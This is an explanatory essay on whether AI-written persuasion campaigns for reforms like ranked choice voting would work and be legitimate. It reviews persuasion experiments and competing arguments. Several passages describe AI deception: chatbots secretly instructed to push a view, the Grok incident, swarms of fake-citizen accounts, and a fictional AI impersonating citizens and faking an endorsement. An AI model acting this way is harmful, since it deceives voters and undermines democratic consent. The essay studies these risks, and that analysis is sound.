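# AI-written persuasion campaigns for democratic reform: would they work, and would they be legitimate?

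## What an AI campaign for institutional reform would be

An AI campaign for institutional reform is an organised attempt to change political rules by using AI systems to argue the case to voters. These systems are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which can write a leaflet, hold a conversation or run a social media account. Institutional reform means changing the rules that decide who wins political power, how officeholders share it and what limits it. Examples include a new voting system, an independent commission to draw electoral districts, and a permanent citizens' assembly, in which randomly selected citizens study an issue for weeks or months and recommend a decision.

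Most political campaigns concern ordinary policy, such as a tax or a minimum wage. Voters who come to dislike a new tax can elect a legislature that repeals it. A new voting system changes how they elect that legislature, so the side that wins the change may benefit in every later election, and voters who regret it have to undo it under the new rules. Officeholders often have the power to change the existing rules, but they have a reason to keep them because they won under them.

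### Ranked choice voting

Ranked choice voting is one such reform, and Americans have fought over it repeatedly. Most recently, Alaskans voted in November 2026 to keep it (Percival, 2026, *Alaska voters reject ranked-choice repeal after chaotic election*). Under plurality voting, the usual American system, each voter picks one candidate and whoever gets the most votes wins, even with well under half of them. Under ranked choice voting, voters rank the candidates in order of preference, and a candidate with a majority of first choices wins. If nobody has a majority, officials eliminate the last-placed candidate and pass each of those ballots to the next choice marked on it. They repeat this until someone has a majority of the ballots still in the count.

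New York City's 2021 Democratic mayoral primary took eight rounds of counting. *Simpler Than You Think* (2026), an analysis of 110 ranked choice elections, reproduces the official figures. Eric Adams led the first round with 30.7%, ahead of Maya Wiley with 21.4% and Kathryn Garcia with 19.6%. Garcia gained more than Wiley as officials eliminated weaker candidates, and overtook her when they eliminated Andrew Yang. That left Wiley in last place, and of her 254,728 ballots, 130,384 went to Garcia, 49,856 to Adams and 74,488 to neither. Adams beat Garcia by 404,513 votes to 397,316.

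The main argument for the system is that it weakens the "spoiler" effect, in which a minor candidate draws votes from a similar major one and a third candidate wins as a result. Voters can rank the minor candidate first, knowing that their vote will go to their next choice if that candidate is eliminated. R Street, a think tank that supports the system, also argues that it rewards candidates for representing their constituency more closely.

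Opponents of ranked-choice voting object mainly to its complexity, and in particular to "exhausted" ballots, those with no remaining candidate to pass to. New York had 140,202 of them by the last round, so Adams's 50.4% of the final count came from about 43% of everyone who had voted. The Heritage Foundation's *Ranked Choice Voting Is a Bad Choice* makes the same objection, citing a 2018 congressional race in Maine where Bruce Poliquin led the first round but lost to Jared Golden after transfers, with 14,076 ballots exhausted. Not all exhausted ballots are mistakes, since voters may leave candidates unranked on purpose, as the National Conference of State Legislatures notes (NCSL 2023). They also seldom decide who wins. *Simpler Than You Think* filled in the missing rankings under several models of voters' preferences and found that the winners in 107 of the 110 elections were very unlikely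 to change. An honest advocate would still have to concede that eight rounds are harder to follow than a single tally.

All this takes a while to explain, and most voters know little about electoral systems. *Support for Ranked Choice Voting across Race and Partisanship* reports survey research in which a brief explanation of vote transfers did not raise support for ranked choice voting, and telling people that the system is confusing barely lowered it. Short messages may be too short for this subject, which is one reason to wonder whether a longer conversation with a chatbot could do better.

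### Two routes to reform

In some American states, campaigners can draft a law and put it to a popular vote if enough voters sign a petition. The sponsors of Alaska's repeal proposal needed 34,098 valid signatures from at least 30 House districts, and according to Ballotpedia (2026) they collected 42,837. Even then, the legislature could have voided the initiative by passing substantially the same law. Legislatures can also refer questions to voters without a petition.

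The other route is an ordinary bill, where voters matter only through the pressure they put on their representatives. Lately, legislatures have mostly used such bills to block reform. In March 2026 Ohio became the 19th state to ban ranked choice voting (Ballotpedia, *Ohio becomes second state this year to ban ranked-choice voting*, 2026), and Republicans controlled both legislative chambers in all 19 when the bans passed. IGPA's *Report Explores Partisan Preferences Toward Ranked Choice Voting*, from a policy institute at the University of Illinois, reports that in most of the roll calls nearly all Republicans voted for the bans and nearly all Democrats voted against them. Incumbents' desire to protect their seats cannot fully explain the bans, since the Democrats who opposed them were incumbents too.

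Support from the legislature may not be enough either. In April 2026 Maine's highest court advised that a bill extending ranked choice voting to state offices would violate the state constitution, which requires election by "a plurality of votes", according to Bloomberg Law's *Maine Supreme Court Rules Against Expanded Ranked-Choice Voting* (2026).

### Messages, conversations and invented people

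*Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) defines AI persuasion as AI systems altering their users' beliefs, whether or not anyone intended it. A reform campaign sets out to alter beliefs, and it has three rather different tools for doing so.

In the simplest kind of campaign, a model writes a fixed message for voters to read, such as an email, advertisement or leaflet. The campaign can check every word before the message goes out.

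In a conversation, the model can respond to a voter's particular objections, as a canvasser does on the doorstep. Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, in *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, expected that campaigns could soon use language models for canvassing on an unprecedented scale. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared a 200-word message with a conversation on the same issues, using the same model to produce both. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes, and were 41% more persuasive than the messages with one model and 52% more with another. Campaigns have less control over conversations, because nobody can vet in advance what a model will write in a million separate chats. A campaign can tailor either a message or a conversation to what it knows about the voter.

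AI agents can also run whole populations of social media accounts. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, call such a population a malicious swarm when the agents

- keep persistent identities and memories,
- coordinate towards a shared goal while varying their tone and content,
- adapt in real time to how people and platforms react,
- need little human oversight, and
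- can work across several platforms.

*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) distinguishes AI swarms from ordinary botnets and from invented personas that human operators still direct. A reform group could do a good deal with human-directed personas. The accounts persuade mostly by their number. People tend to conform to the views of those around them, so a crowd of apparently independent supporters can shift opinion even if no single post contains a good argument. Schroeder and colleagues call the result "synthetic consensus".

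### A proposal at 46%

In an imaginary state, 2 million people will vote on whether to adopt ranked choice voting, and the proposal polls at 46%. That figure is realistic, since state proposals to adopt the system had averaged 45.7% of the vote up to 2025, according to Ballotpedia's *Ranked-choice voting ballot measures*. If everyone else votes no, the proposal loses by 1,080,000 to 920,000. To win, campaigners must persuade 80,001 no voters to vote yes, or just over 4% of those voting. They could instead turn out supporters who would otherwise have stayed at home, but they would need 160,001 of them, because each convert adds a yes and removes a no.

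Four points may not sound like much. But a campaign reaches only some of the voters, and the overall shift is roughly

share of voters reached × average effect on those reached.

If a campaign gets 40% of voters to attend to its argument, it needs an average effect of slightly more than 10 percentage points among them. If only 10% attend to it, the campaign needs an effect of more than 40 points, far more than campaigners should expect.

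The group behind the proposal could run its campaign in several ways. These differ in what voters hear about ranked choice voting, and at least as much in what voters know about the source.

An *open campaign* uses a labelled AI with a named sponsor. It makes accurate arguments and answers objections, including awkward ones about exhausted ballots. Schroeder and colleagues are generally alarmed about AI in politics, but they accept that tools with clear disclosure and no impersonation might broaden civic engagement.

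A *one-sided tailored campaign* also makes only true statements, but it selects them to fit each voter and doesn't disclose that an AI wrote them. For example, a voter who backs a small party reads about spoilers, and one who is tired of extreme candidates reads about broad appeal, but neither reads about exhausted ballots.

In a *fake-citizen campaign*, AI accounts pose as ordinary residents who support the reform. This deceives readers about who is speaking and how many speakers there are, even if the accounts never post a false statement about voting systems.

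In a *hidden-instruction campaign*, the company behind a general chatbot secretly instructs it to favour the reform whenever the subject comes up. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) recounts a cruder case from May 2025, when the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Users could hardly miss those claims, but a chatbot that merely leaned towards one side of a debate about voting systems would be much harder to notice.

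### How researchers measure persuasion

Suppose support for the proposal rises from 46% to 49% during the campaign. The campaign may not have caused the rise, because the news, the economy and the other side's mistakes also move opinion. To measure a message's effect, researchers choose at random who receives it. In an experiment on immigration policy reported in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), some participants talked with a chatbot that argued one side, some watched a 30-to-60-second video of a human advocate, and a control group watched a video unrelated to politics. Because the groups are chosen at random, they should be alike on average in everything except the message they received, so a difference in their later opinions beyond what chance would produce is the effect of the message.

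When the outcome is yes or no, researchers can give the effect in percentage points. If 50% of the treated group and 46% of the control group support a proposal, the effect is 4 points. When people answer on a scale, researchers often divide the shift in the average answer by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the answers are, so that they can compare studies that use different scales.

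In an experiment by Velez and colleagues, 3,160 people spent eight weeks using a chatbot that the researchers had built. For one group, the researchers secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against the user's existing view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the topic arose naturally. The other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them finished with a single, openly persuasive conversation on the subject. The hidden arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or 0.05 of a point on a five-point scale. The open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.49 of a point.

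The 0.034 is an intent-to-treat effect, an average over everyone assigned to the persuasive chatbot, including the 40% to whom it never mentioned basic income. If the instructions had no effect on those people, the effect on the rest was about 0.06. The 0.034 figure is more useful for predicting an election, because people who never heard the argument also vote.

To see what such shifts might mean at the polls, Velez and colleagues recoded one survey question as a hypothetical vote, counting supporters as yes and everyone neutral or opposed as no. The hidden arguments shifted the vote by 1 point, too little to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation shifted it by 21. It would be a mistake to apply the 21 points to the imaginary state, because the chatbot argued against whatever each person already believed. The figure therefore combines opponents talked into basic income with supporters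 talked out of it. Supporters moved further (0.42 standard deviations against 0.22), but a reform campaign has to win over opponents.

The word "points" can also mislead. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, and the effects are differences in the average rating. A voter can therefore move ten points, from 20 to 30, and still vote no.

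Even a real change of opinion may not lead to action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models talk to nearly 15,000 British adults, either asking them to sign real petitions, on subjects that included democratic reform, or discussing something neutral. In the second of their two studies, the persuasive conversations raised signing by 19.7 percentage points, while support for the petitions rose by only 0.15 standard deviations. Across the 15 versions of the conversation in the first study, the effect on opinions was almost unrelated to the effect on signing (the correlation was 0.05). An exploratory analysis suggests this is because opinions shifted mainly among people who had not supported the cause, whereas the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. Political scientists call changing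 people's opinions persuasion and getting supporters to act mobilisation. In the imaginary state, mobilisation would greatly help to collect the signatures that put ranked choice voting on the ballot, but with support at 46%, it would be a less efficient way to win the vote.

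## Four answers, each in its strongest form

Writers on AI and politics disagree about whether a campaign like the one in the imaginary state would work and whether anyone should want it to. Their arguments fall into four groups. Most are about elections or referendums in general, so they need some adapting to apply to ranked choice voting.

### Ordinary advocacy, made cheaper

The most favourable view is that a reform group using AI is doing what reform groups have always done, at lower cost. No single author appears to make this whole case for institutional reform, so the version below combines the views of writers who each hold part of it. Some of them would reject the conclusion.

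1. Many voters reject a reform because nobody has explained it to them.
2. When people learn how a reform works they often move towards it, at least for some reforms.
3. AI can explain a reform and answer each voter's objections at low cost.
4. AI changes minds mainly by giving people facts and arguments.
5. Democracy permits anyone to persuade voters with facts and arguments.

An AI campaign for a reform is therefore legitimate, and it can win votes that the reform was losing only because people did not understand it.

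Ontario's 2007 referendum offers some support for the first two premises. A citizens' assembly had proposed a mixed-member proportional system, in which voters choose both a local representative and a party, and extra seats bring each party's total closer to its share of the vote. Ontarians rejected it. According to *Ontario's Referendum on Proportional Representation*, from the Canadian policy institute IRPP, over 65% of voters felt very or somewhat familiar with the proposal, and these voters were more likely to support it. They were also the only voters whose attitudes to electoral reform were related to how they voted. Others could feel strongly about proportionality and fairness and still not connect those feelings with the question on the ballot. A campaigner will see them as people who already shared the reform's aims and only needed someone to explain it. But familiarity may not have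 caused the support, since people who liked the idea had more reason to read about it.

In *How Artificial Intelligence Can Aid Democracy*, Schneier, Farrell and Sanders (2023) imagined citizens asking a model with expert knowledge of a policy to explain it. The model would be "unfailingly available and endlessly patient". They said this depended on solving the problem of models inventing facts, and they wanted a government to build the model so that citizens need not rely on large technology companies. They saw nothing odd in people using a machine's words, since influential people already have speechwriters and people who sign petitions endorse words somebody else wrote.

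The low cost matters most to groups without much money. Campaigns spent $1.9 billion on online political advertising in the 2024 American elections, according to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025). A cheap chatbot could give a poor campaign the kind of personal contact that used to require a large staff. That would help reformers especially, because their opponents often already hold office. Bailey and Torres leave open whether the change will strengthen or erode democratic debate.

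Stafford defends the premise about facts and arguments in *Language models are persuasive*, a newsletter essay arguing that the models' persuasiveness is good news. In the large British experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues told models to try various techniques, such as moral reframing or stressing that other people agree. The most effective instruction was to provide facts and evidence. Telling a model to persuade regardless of the truth made it no more persuasive. Stafford concludes that there are no magic words for changing a citizen's mind, and that models persuade in the way people do. He compares them to books, which can also mislead readers with lies, a danger societies have long lived with. He also expects voters to hear from the other side and to stop trusting models that turn out to be unreliable. He concedes that the more persuasive models in those experiments tended to be less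 accurate.

Dan Williams, who writes about the information environment, calls language models "a technocratising force", because they shift influence back towards experts after social media had shifted it away. Roper (2026) quotes this passage with approval in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* Even without a campaign, a chatbot that passed on the views of specialists in electoral systems would help reforms that most of them favoured and hurt reforms that they disliked.

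The last premise is moral. Argyle (2025) writes in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* that democratic governments depend on persuasion to gain and keep their authority, and ideally voters change their opinions when they meet better evidence. But Argyle adds that people must be able to consider reliable information about many positions. The open campaign easily meets this condition because it answers awkward objections. It is harder to show that the one-sided tailored campaign does. Its defender would probably say that the condition applies to the contest as a whole, as in a court, where each lawyer argues for one client and the jury hears both. The argument does not support a fake-citizen campaign, which relies heavily on an invented crowd to persuade people, or a hidden-instruction campaign, whose users do not know that they are listening to an advocate.

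### It would barely work

In *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Felix Simon and Sacha Altay argue that most of the alarm about AI and elections comes from overestimating what any campaign can do. They don't object to persuasion, which they call essential to democracy because it lets societies settle disputes without force, but they expect AI to add little to it. Their case, applied to a reform campaign, runs roughly as follows.

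1. Votes depend mostly on party loyalty, social identity and personal circumstances, and campaign messages barely shift them.
2. A message has no effect on people who never notice it, and at election time voters already receive more messages than they can attend to.
3. AI makes messages cheaper to write without making them cheaper to deliver.
4. Fitting messages to individual voters adds little to their effect.
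5. If AI could overcome these obstacles, the elections of 2024 should have shown clear signs of it, and they did not.

Therefore an AI campaign would change few votes.

To show how hard persuasion is, Simon and Altay cite an experiment that exposed 1.7 million persuadable American voters to an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal impact. Vargiu and Nai (2025) say in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature*, that political advertising realistically shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. Suppose the campaign in the imaginary state did slightly better, reaching 40% of voters and moving them by a full point. It would gain 0.4 points overall, or 8,000 of the 80,001 converts it needs.

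An AI conversation might well persuade better than an advertisement, but a campaign first has to get voters to take part in one. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) divides political persuasion into two steps, in which a voter first receives a message and then accepts or rejects it. It concludes that campaigns could scale up traditional methods much more easily than chatbot persuasion, but warns that this might change. Simon and Altay consider two ways to deliver a tailored message. A chatbot could deliver it during a conversation, but when they wrote, no AI company had said it would sell political parties such access, and they doubted that users would welcome it. Otherwise the campaign has to use existing platforms, where it pays for attention as before. In the experiments that found large effects, researchers avoided this problem by paying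 people to talk to the model.

They argue against tailoring messages to individual voters. In experiments with GPT-4, an OpenAI model, tailored messages were persuasive, but not detectably more so than generic ones. Voter data is often incomplete or out of date, and people dislike messages that seem to draw on too much personal information. Campaigns also underuse the tools they have. A report by Higher Ground Labs, a group aligned with the Democrats, found that most campaign teams in 2024 used AI for chores like drafting emails and managing event logistics. The more ambitious uses mostly came from staff members experimenting on their own.

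The essay's discussion of the 2024 elections has attracted the most notice, perhaps because so many people had predicted disaster. In India, researchers examined 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages and found AI-generated content in fewer than two dozen. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, confirmed 16 viral cases of AI-enabled disinformation or deepfakes (realistic fabricated recordings or images) during the UK general election. Meta reported that AI accounted for less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers identified on its platforms around that year's elections. The best-known apparent counterexample is from Slovakia in 2023, where a fake recording of a pro-European candidate discussing electoral fraud went viral two days before the vote and a pro-Russian candidate won. Simon and Altay think existing divisions and distrust of institutions probably explain both the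 recording's success and the result.

They think the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects in those elections but leaves room for subtler ones, and they want much better data. The figures also cover mainly deceptive content that went viral, so they would leave out a chatbot's honest private conversations about voting systems. Linzer and Harper (2025), in *Countdown to the Midterms*, agree that AI caused no catastrophe in 2024 but warn against mistaking that for stability.

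Simon and Altay concede in the essay that AI content could have a stronger effect where little other information circulates, which matters a good deal for institutional reform. A presidential election is the opposite case, with billions of dollars of advertising and voters who settled on a party years ago. A ballot question about vote transfers may be closer to the case they describe, since many voters will come to it with no firm opinion.

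Their general conclusion has held up well enough that others repeat it. In an opinion piece, *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon restates it in response to the British experiments. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will go on consuming little political news and that durable changes in public opinion will remain difficult to achieve at scale. The eight-week trial by Velez and colleagues is consistent with this, since hidden arguments hardly moved opinion.

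### It might work and would spoil the result

In the spring of 2029, posts under the hashtag #TakeBackOurCountry fill social media in a large European country. They look like heartfelt messages from neighbours, but an AI model with secret funders is behind them. The model has found widespread anxiety about immigration and the economy. It drafts a legally sound citizens' initiative for mass deportations and a near-total halt to asylum claims, then organises the collection of signatures in days. During the campaign, it poses as mothers, soldiers and factory workers to argue for the measure in local dialects across thousands of forums, and a fake recording makes it seem that a political leader has endorsed it. The measure passes with 58% of the vote, and a constitutional crisis and violent protests follow.

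This is the fictional opening of *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026), an essay by David Altman, a political scientist at the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile. Altman has studied direct democracy for years and argues that citizens' initiatives can act as a safety valve, because they give people a formal way to press their grievances between elections. He worries that initiatives do this only under certain conditions, and that AI removes those conditions.

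Until now, he argues, an initiative's sponsors needed lawyers to write a text that would survive in court, and then a large organisation to collect signatures. AI can draft the text and direct volunteers to the streets where likely supporters live. It can also invent online supporters who celebrate the movement's growth, and real people may then join because it looks successful. The old requirements kept out some worthy proposals along with the bad ones, but they also forced sponsors to win over other people early on.

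His argument in premise form:

1. A citizens' initiative gives a legitimate and stable result only if citizens debate it together, civil society is strong enough to contest it, and people trust the process.
2. AI lets a small group draft an initiative, qualify it for the ballot and win the vote, with little need to build a coalition.
3. Personalised persuasion replaces the common debate with millions of private ones.
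4. Unions, charities and community groups cannot match the speed and volume of an AI campaign.
5. AI persuasion makes it hard to know who is answerable for an argument, and gives the losing side reason to doubt the outcome.

Therefore an AI campaign can win the vote and still leave the result without legitimacy.

Altman's most distinctive claim is that tailored persuasion deprives voters of a shared debate. In his example, a retiree sees a video about immigration and pensions, a young environmentalist sees one about overpopulation, and a liberal hears that religious immigrants threaten women's rights. All three may vote for the same measure without having taken part in the same discussion. The one-sided tailored campaign for ranked choice voting would divide voters in the same way, and opponents might never see the arguments they need to answer. Altman also distrusts plain-language summaries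 from AI. Voters who read one may feel informed while knowing nothing of the trade-offs, and would then be voting on "a simplified shadow of the proposal". Someone who sees AI as a cheap and patient explainer would consider the same summary a public service.

Altman values civil society for two reasons. Independent groups can resist a proposal that serves a party or a wealthy interest, and their members refine what they want by arguing in meetings. Those discussions take time, and an AI campaign can produce a million messages before a union has called a press conference. He fears that the richest organisations will be the best able to imitate a popular movement, while Bailey and Torres expect nearly the opposite.

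He argues that even after a free and fair count, the losers could reasonably ask whether they had seen a democratic choice or "a technologically augmented coup". That doubt would be particularly awkward for a new voting system, because it would carry over to every legislature elected under that system.

The invented citizens and the fake recording make the story easy to condemn, but the objection about private debates applies even when every statement is true. A campaign could avoid much of that objection by publishing its arguments and offering everyone the same ones. Critics could still complain that ordinary groups cannot keep up, and the losing side might still be suspicious.

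### Use AI to help citizens deliberate

James Fishkin, an American political scientist, is known for the deliberative poll, which starts without a chosen answer, whereas a reform group normally decides what it wants and then tries to persuade voters. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced materials, let them discuss the issue in moderated small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. The second survey is meant to indicate what the whole public would think if it had the time and conditions to think properly. Citizens' assemblies apply the same idea at greater length.

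Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, wants AI to make this sort of thing possible for far more people. Her arguments, Fishkin's method and the constructive half of Altman's essay together suggest the following case.

1. Citizens should decide the rules of political power after hearing competing arguments and discussing them with people who disagree.
2. A one-sided campaign does not give them this, even if everything in it is true.
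3. Ordinary citizens can reach a considered judgement if organisers give them time, balanced information and good moderation.
4. Moderating, translating and summarising are expensive, which has kept serious deliberation small.
5. AI can do much of this work cheaply, without arguing for a particular outcome.

Therefore people who want to reform political institutions should use AI to help citizens deliberate, and should respect what they decide.

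The third premise relies on random selection as well as good conditions. According to *AI and Democratic Publics*, advocates of random selection argue that a large and diverse enough sample can represent the public, draw on many kinds of knowledge, and avoid some of the polarisation of ordinary politics. Governments have tried it often. Landemore (2023), in *Fostering More Inclusive Democracy with AI*, cites an OECD count of close to 600 cases.

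Larger exercises have tended to sacrifice depth. France's Great National Debate of 2019 drew 1.5 million participants, and politicians who run consultations on that scale can receive more comments than they can read. Landemore thinks AI could help with this. She cites research in which trained undergraduates compared summaries of deliberations and judged the AI's to be 50% more accurate than those by human coders. Another of her examples is Pol.is, a platform used in Taiwan, where people vote on one another's statements and the software maps clusters of opinion, showing where they agree. A newer version lets a participant question a language model that represents a cluster's views. This is close to what a persuasive chatbot does, except that the participant can also question the other clusters.

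AI can also chair a discussion. In December 2022 Meta brought together 6,000 users from 32 countries, speaking 19 languages, to discuss bullying in virtual worlds, and an automated facilitator managed speaking times and kept the discussions moving. Landemore acknowledges that nobody has shown AI facilitators to be better than human ones, but she argues that much cheaper facilitators might allow deliberation to grow from thousands of people to millions.

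Schneier and colleagues, whose patient explainer supported the case for cheap advocacy, also support this answer. They hoped that AI could run electronic town meetings, pick out unusual arguments that people found compelling, and keep insults to a minimum. They proposed starting with local decisions, such as how to spend part of a town's budget. Altman calls his preferred future "augmented deliberation", in which AI improves public reasoning rather than just counting preferences faster.

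This is hard for a campaigner to accept, because it means giving up control of the answer. A group that pays for an assembly on ranked choice voting may find that the members prefer plurality voting, or want a proportional system that the group never considered. Landemore and Fishkin would presumably accept either result, and whether deliberation tends to favour reform is an empirical question. An assembly of a hundred people would also leave nearly all of the imaginary state's voters where they started. Either AI has to bring real deliberation to a large part of the electorate, or the other voters need a reason to take guidance from the few who deliberated.

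### Where they disagree

Simon and Altay's *Don't Panic (Yet)* and Altman's argument cannot both be wholly right about the same campaign, because if AI barely moves voters, it cannot manufacture a 58% majority. But Simon and Altay could be right about a presidential race, for example, and Altman about an obscure ballot question.

Parts of Altman's argument would hold even if AI persuaded hardly anyone. An AI that drafts laws and finds willing signatories could put more initiatives on the ballot without changing anyone's opinion. People may also lose trust in a result because they *believe* AI swung it. Simon similarly worries in his opinion piece that suspicion of AI meddling could weaken democracy even if little or no meddling takes place.

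Experiments have not yet settled how persuasive AI is. Vargiu and Nai judge that AI persuasion "operates on a different scale" from advertising, and they report double-digit shifts on a 100-point scale in conversations about a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. But they add that real voters can ignore a chatbot and hear many competing messages. An earlier comparison found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion, whereas *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* found that newer models outperformed real campaign advertisements. These results are consistent if AI is persuasive once people are listening, in which case a campaign's effect would depend heavily on how many people listen.

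The writers split differently on whether tailoring messages to each voter makes them more persuasive. Stafford, like Simon and Altay, thinks it adds little, while Altman calls personalised narratives "vastly more effective" than broadcast messages. Altman's case may not depend on that claim, because a campaign that shows every voter a different argument breaks up the common debate whether or not the tailoring wins extra votes.

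The moral disagreement is largely about whether each voter should hear both sides, or whether it is enough that the public as a whole does. If it is enough, one-sided advocacy is fine so long as opponents can reply. Otherwise, a campaign may fall short even if it is accurate and persuasive.

| Point in dispute | Ordinary advocacy | Barely works | Spoils the result | Deliberation instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
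| *Fact:* can AI arguments win a reform vote? | Yes, where voters lacked an explanation | Very unlikely | Yes | Takes no position |
| *Fact:* does tailoring add much persuasive force? | No | No | Yes | Takes no position |
| *Fact:* do informed citizens favour reform? | Often, for some reforms | Takes no position | Takes no position | Let them deliberate and find out |
| *Value:* may a campaign argue only one side? | Yes, if opponents can reply | Yes, if voters still meet other views | Not through millions of private messages | Not as the basis for changing the rules |
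| *Value:* what makes the result legitimate? | A free vote after open argument | Fair electoral institutions and a free press | Shared debate, strong civil society and trust | The considered judgement of citizens |

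## How far ordinary campaigns move voters, and how election reforms have fared

An AI campaign has to beat what campaigns can already do with leaflets, canvassers and television. Political scientists have run dozens of experiments on these methods and found that they change very few votes in contests between parties. They change noticeably more on ballot measures, though usually less than the four points that reformers in the imaginary state need.

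### When voters choose between parties

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 existing field experiments with nine new studies, all of real campaigns that used letters, phone calls, doorstep visits and advertisements. Contacting voters in the last two months before a general election gained these campaigns 0.13 percentage points on average, or about one vote for every 800 people contacted. The most optimistic reading of the evidence would be one vote for every 175.

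Few earlier experiments had measured the effect of conversation very precisely, so Kalla and Broockman studied doorstep canvassing by Working America, a large campaign organisation. Working America first recruited voters for an online survey with dozens of questions, so that participants would not connect it with a later visit. Canvassers then knocked on their doors and delivered either a political pitch or a placebo message, chosen at random. Follow-up surveys went only to people the canvassers had reached, so the comparison leaves out everyone who was not at home.

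These canvassers asked voters which issue mattered most to them and then explained the candidates' records on it, which is a simple version of what a chatbot might do. In the final two months of the 2016 campaign, the average effect in the experiments was -0.005 standard deviations, or almost zero.

The canvassers had been effective in an earlier race, raising support for their candidate by about 11 points in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic primary for mayor. In Ohio in late August and early September 2016, they raised support for the Democratic Senate candidate by about six points, but the gain had disappeared by election day. Canvassing closer to the vote had no detectable effect on the Senate race.

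Advertisements do little better. For *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck showed a fresh sample of Americans either real campaign advertisements or one for car insurance in each of 29 weeks of the 2016 presidential campaign. They tested 49 political advertisements on 34,000 people in 59 experiments. On average, an advertisement moved opinion of a candidate by 0.05 on a five-point scale and voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, and the effect on voting intentions was too small to distinguish from zero. People watched because the researchers asked them to and answered questions straight afterwards, so the effect on someone half-watching television at home is presumably smaller. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) tested online advertisements in the field, with more than 1.1 million impressions, and also found only a small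 effect on the Democrats' share of the vote.

Coppock and colleagues checked whether the small average effect hid large effects on some people or from a few advertisements, and found little sign of either. Attack advertisements worked about as well as positive ones, and Democrats, Republicans and independents responded similarly. These results should lower hopes that AI will find the perfect message for each voter, at least in a presidential race.

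Kalla and Broockman think party labels explain most of this. A campaign can tell voters something new or remind them of what they already know. By the last weeks of a general election, the news has covered nearly everything a leaflet could contain, and voters remember the parts they care about. Reminders also do little, because a voter who sees "Democrat" or "Republican" beside a name already has a reason to choose that outweighs most others. Fewer Americans than before hold views that conflict with their party's, so campaigns also have fewer people to win over.

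### When there is no party label

Campaigns on ballot measures, which appear without a party label, do much better than campaigns in general elections. Kalla and Broockman put the average gain at 3.23 points, about 25 times the figure for general elections. This average is uncertain because its 23 estimates come from only five studies, and more than half of them come from a single mail campaign. The true average could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 5 points, but most of the individual estimates show gains. A 2011 doorstep canvass in Ohio on collective bargaining gained 6.5 points. A coalition that phoned and visited voters to oppose five measures at once gained between 3 and 6.3 points on each.

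A smaller test compared partisan and nonpartisan contests within the same doorstep visits. In North Carolina in 2016, canvassers finished their pitch by encouraging voters to take leaflets about two other races. Support rose by about nine points in the nonpartisan race for the state Supreme Court and by about 3.5 points in the partisan race for governor, though the smaller increase could be chance. Kalla and Broockman expected a larger effect in the nonpartisan race, but the estimates are too imprecise to be sure that the effects differ. The presidential advertisements fit the theory less well, because they were no more effective in the primaries, where all the candidates belong to one party, than in the general election. Perhaps Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton were so familiar that voters didn't need a party label to judge them.

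The best evidence on ballot measures comes from Oregon's 2008 election, which Rogers and Middleton (2012) studied in *Are Ballot Initiative Outcomes Influenced by the Campaigns of Independent Groups?* A campaign group called Defend Oregon planned to mail most households in the state a voting guide to the twelve statewide measures, recommending a yes on four and a no on eight. The researchers chose 700 small and medium-sized precincts, with 320,921 voters in total, and randomly selected 200 of those precincts to receive no guides. They could then compare official results rather than rely on survey answers.

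Defend Oregon tailored its guides to each household's politics. Moderate households got a version designed to look especially even-handed, conservative ones read about government waste and taxes, and progressive ones saw the names of progressive organisations they might recognise. Apart from the AI, this was much like the one-sided tailored campaign. The experiment doesn't show whether the tailoring helped, because no precinct received the same guide for every household.

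The guides moved the result in the intended direction on ten of the twelve measures, by 2.5 to 6 points of margin, the gap between yes and no. A voter who switches sides changes the margin by two votes, so this is 1.25 to 3 points of vote share. Neither turnout nor the number of people leaving a measure blank changed much, so the guides seem to have worked by changing people's minds. They probably decided two of the measures. A measure to create mandatory prison sentences for certain crimes lost by 2.1 points, and one on the political use of publicly collected funds lost by 1.0.

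Two of the ten measures proposed changes to electoral rules. Measure 65 would have altered how candidates reach the general election for most partisan offices. Defend Oregon opposed it, and the guides widened its defeat by more than four points, though it would have lost heavily without them. Measure 56 let a simple majority of those voting decide property tax elections held in May and November. Defend Oregon supported it, and the guides added three or four points. The two measures that the guides did not affect also concerned political institutions, namely redistricting and school board elections. But only about a fifth of the targeted households received a guide that mentioned them, and both passed with more than 70% of the vote.

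The result for Measure 56 is encouraging for reformers, because they nearly always want people to vote yes. Some earlier researchers had concluded that campaigns can defeat ballot measures but not pass them, and that supporters mostly waste their money. In Oregon, the guides were about as effective at winning yes votes as no votes.

They were also cheap. Assuming 75 cents per mailing, Rogers and Middleton calculated a cost of $1.84 for each vote added to the margin on each measure. With only one measure to promote, a reform group would pay roughly $22 a vote if the guide worked equally well.

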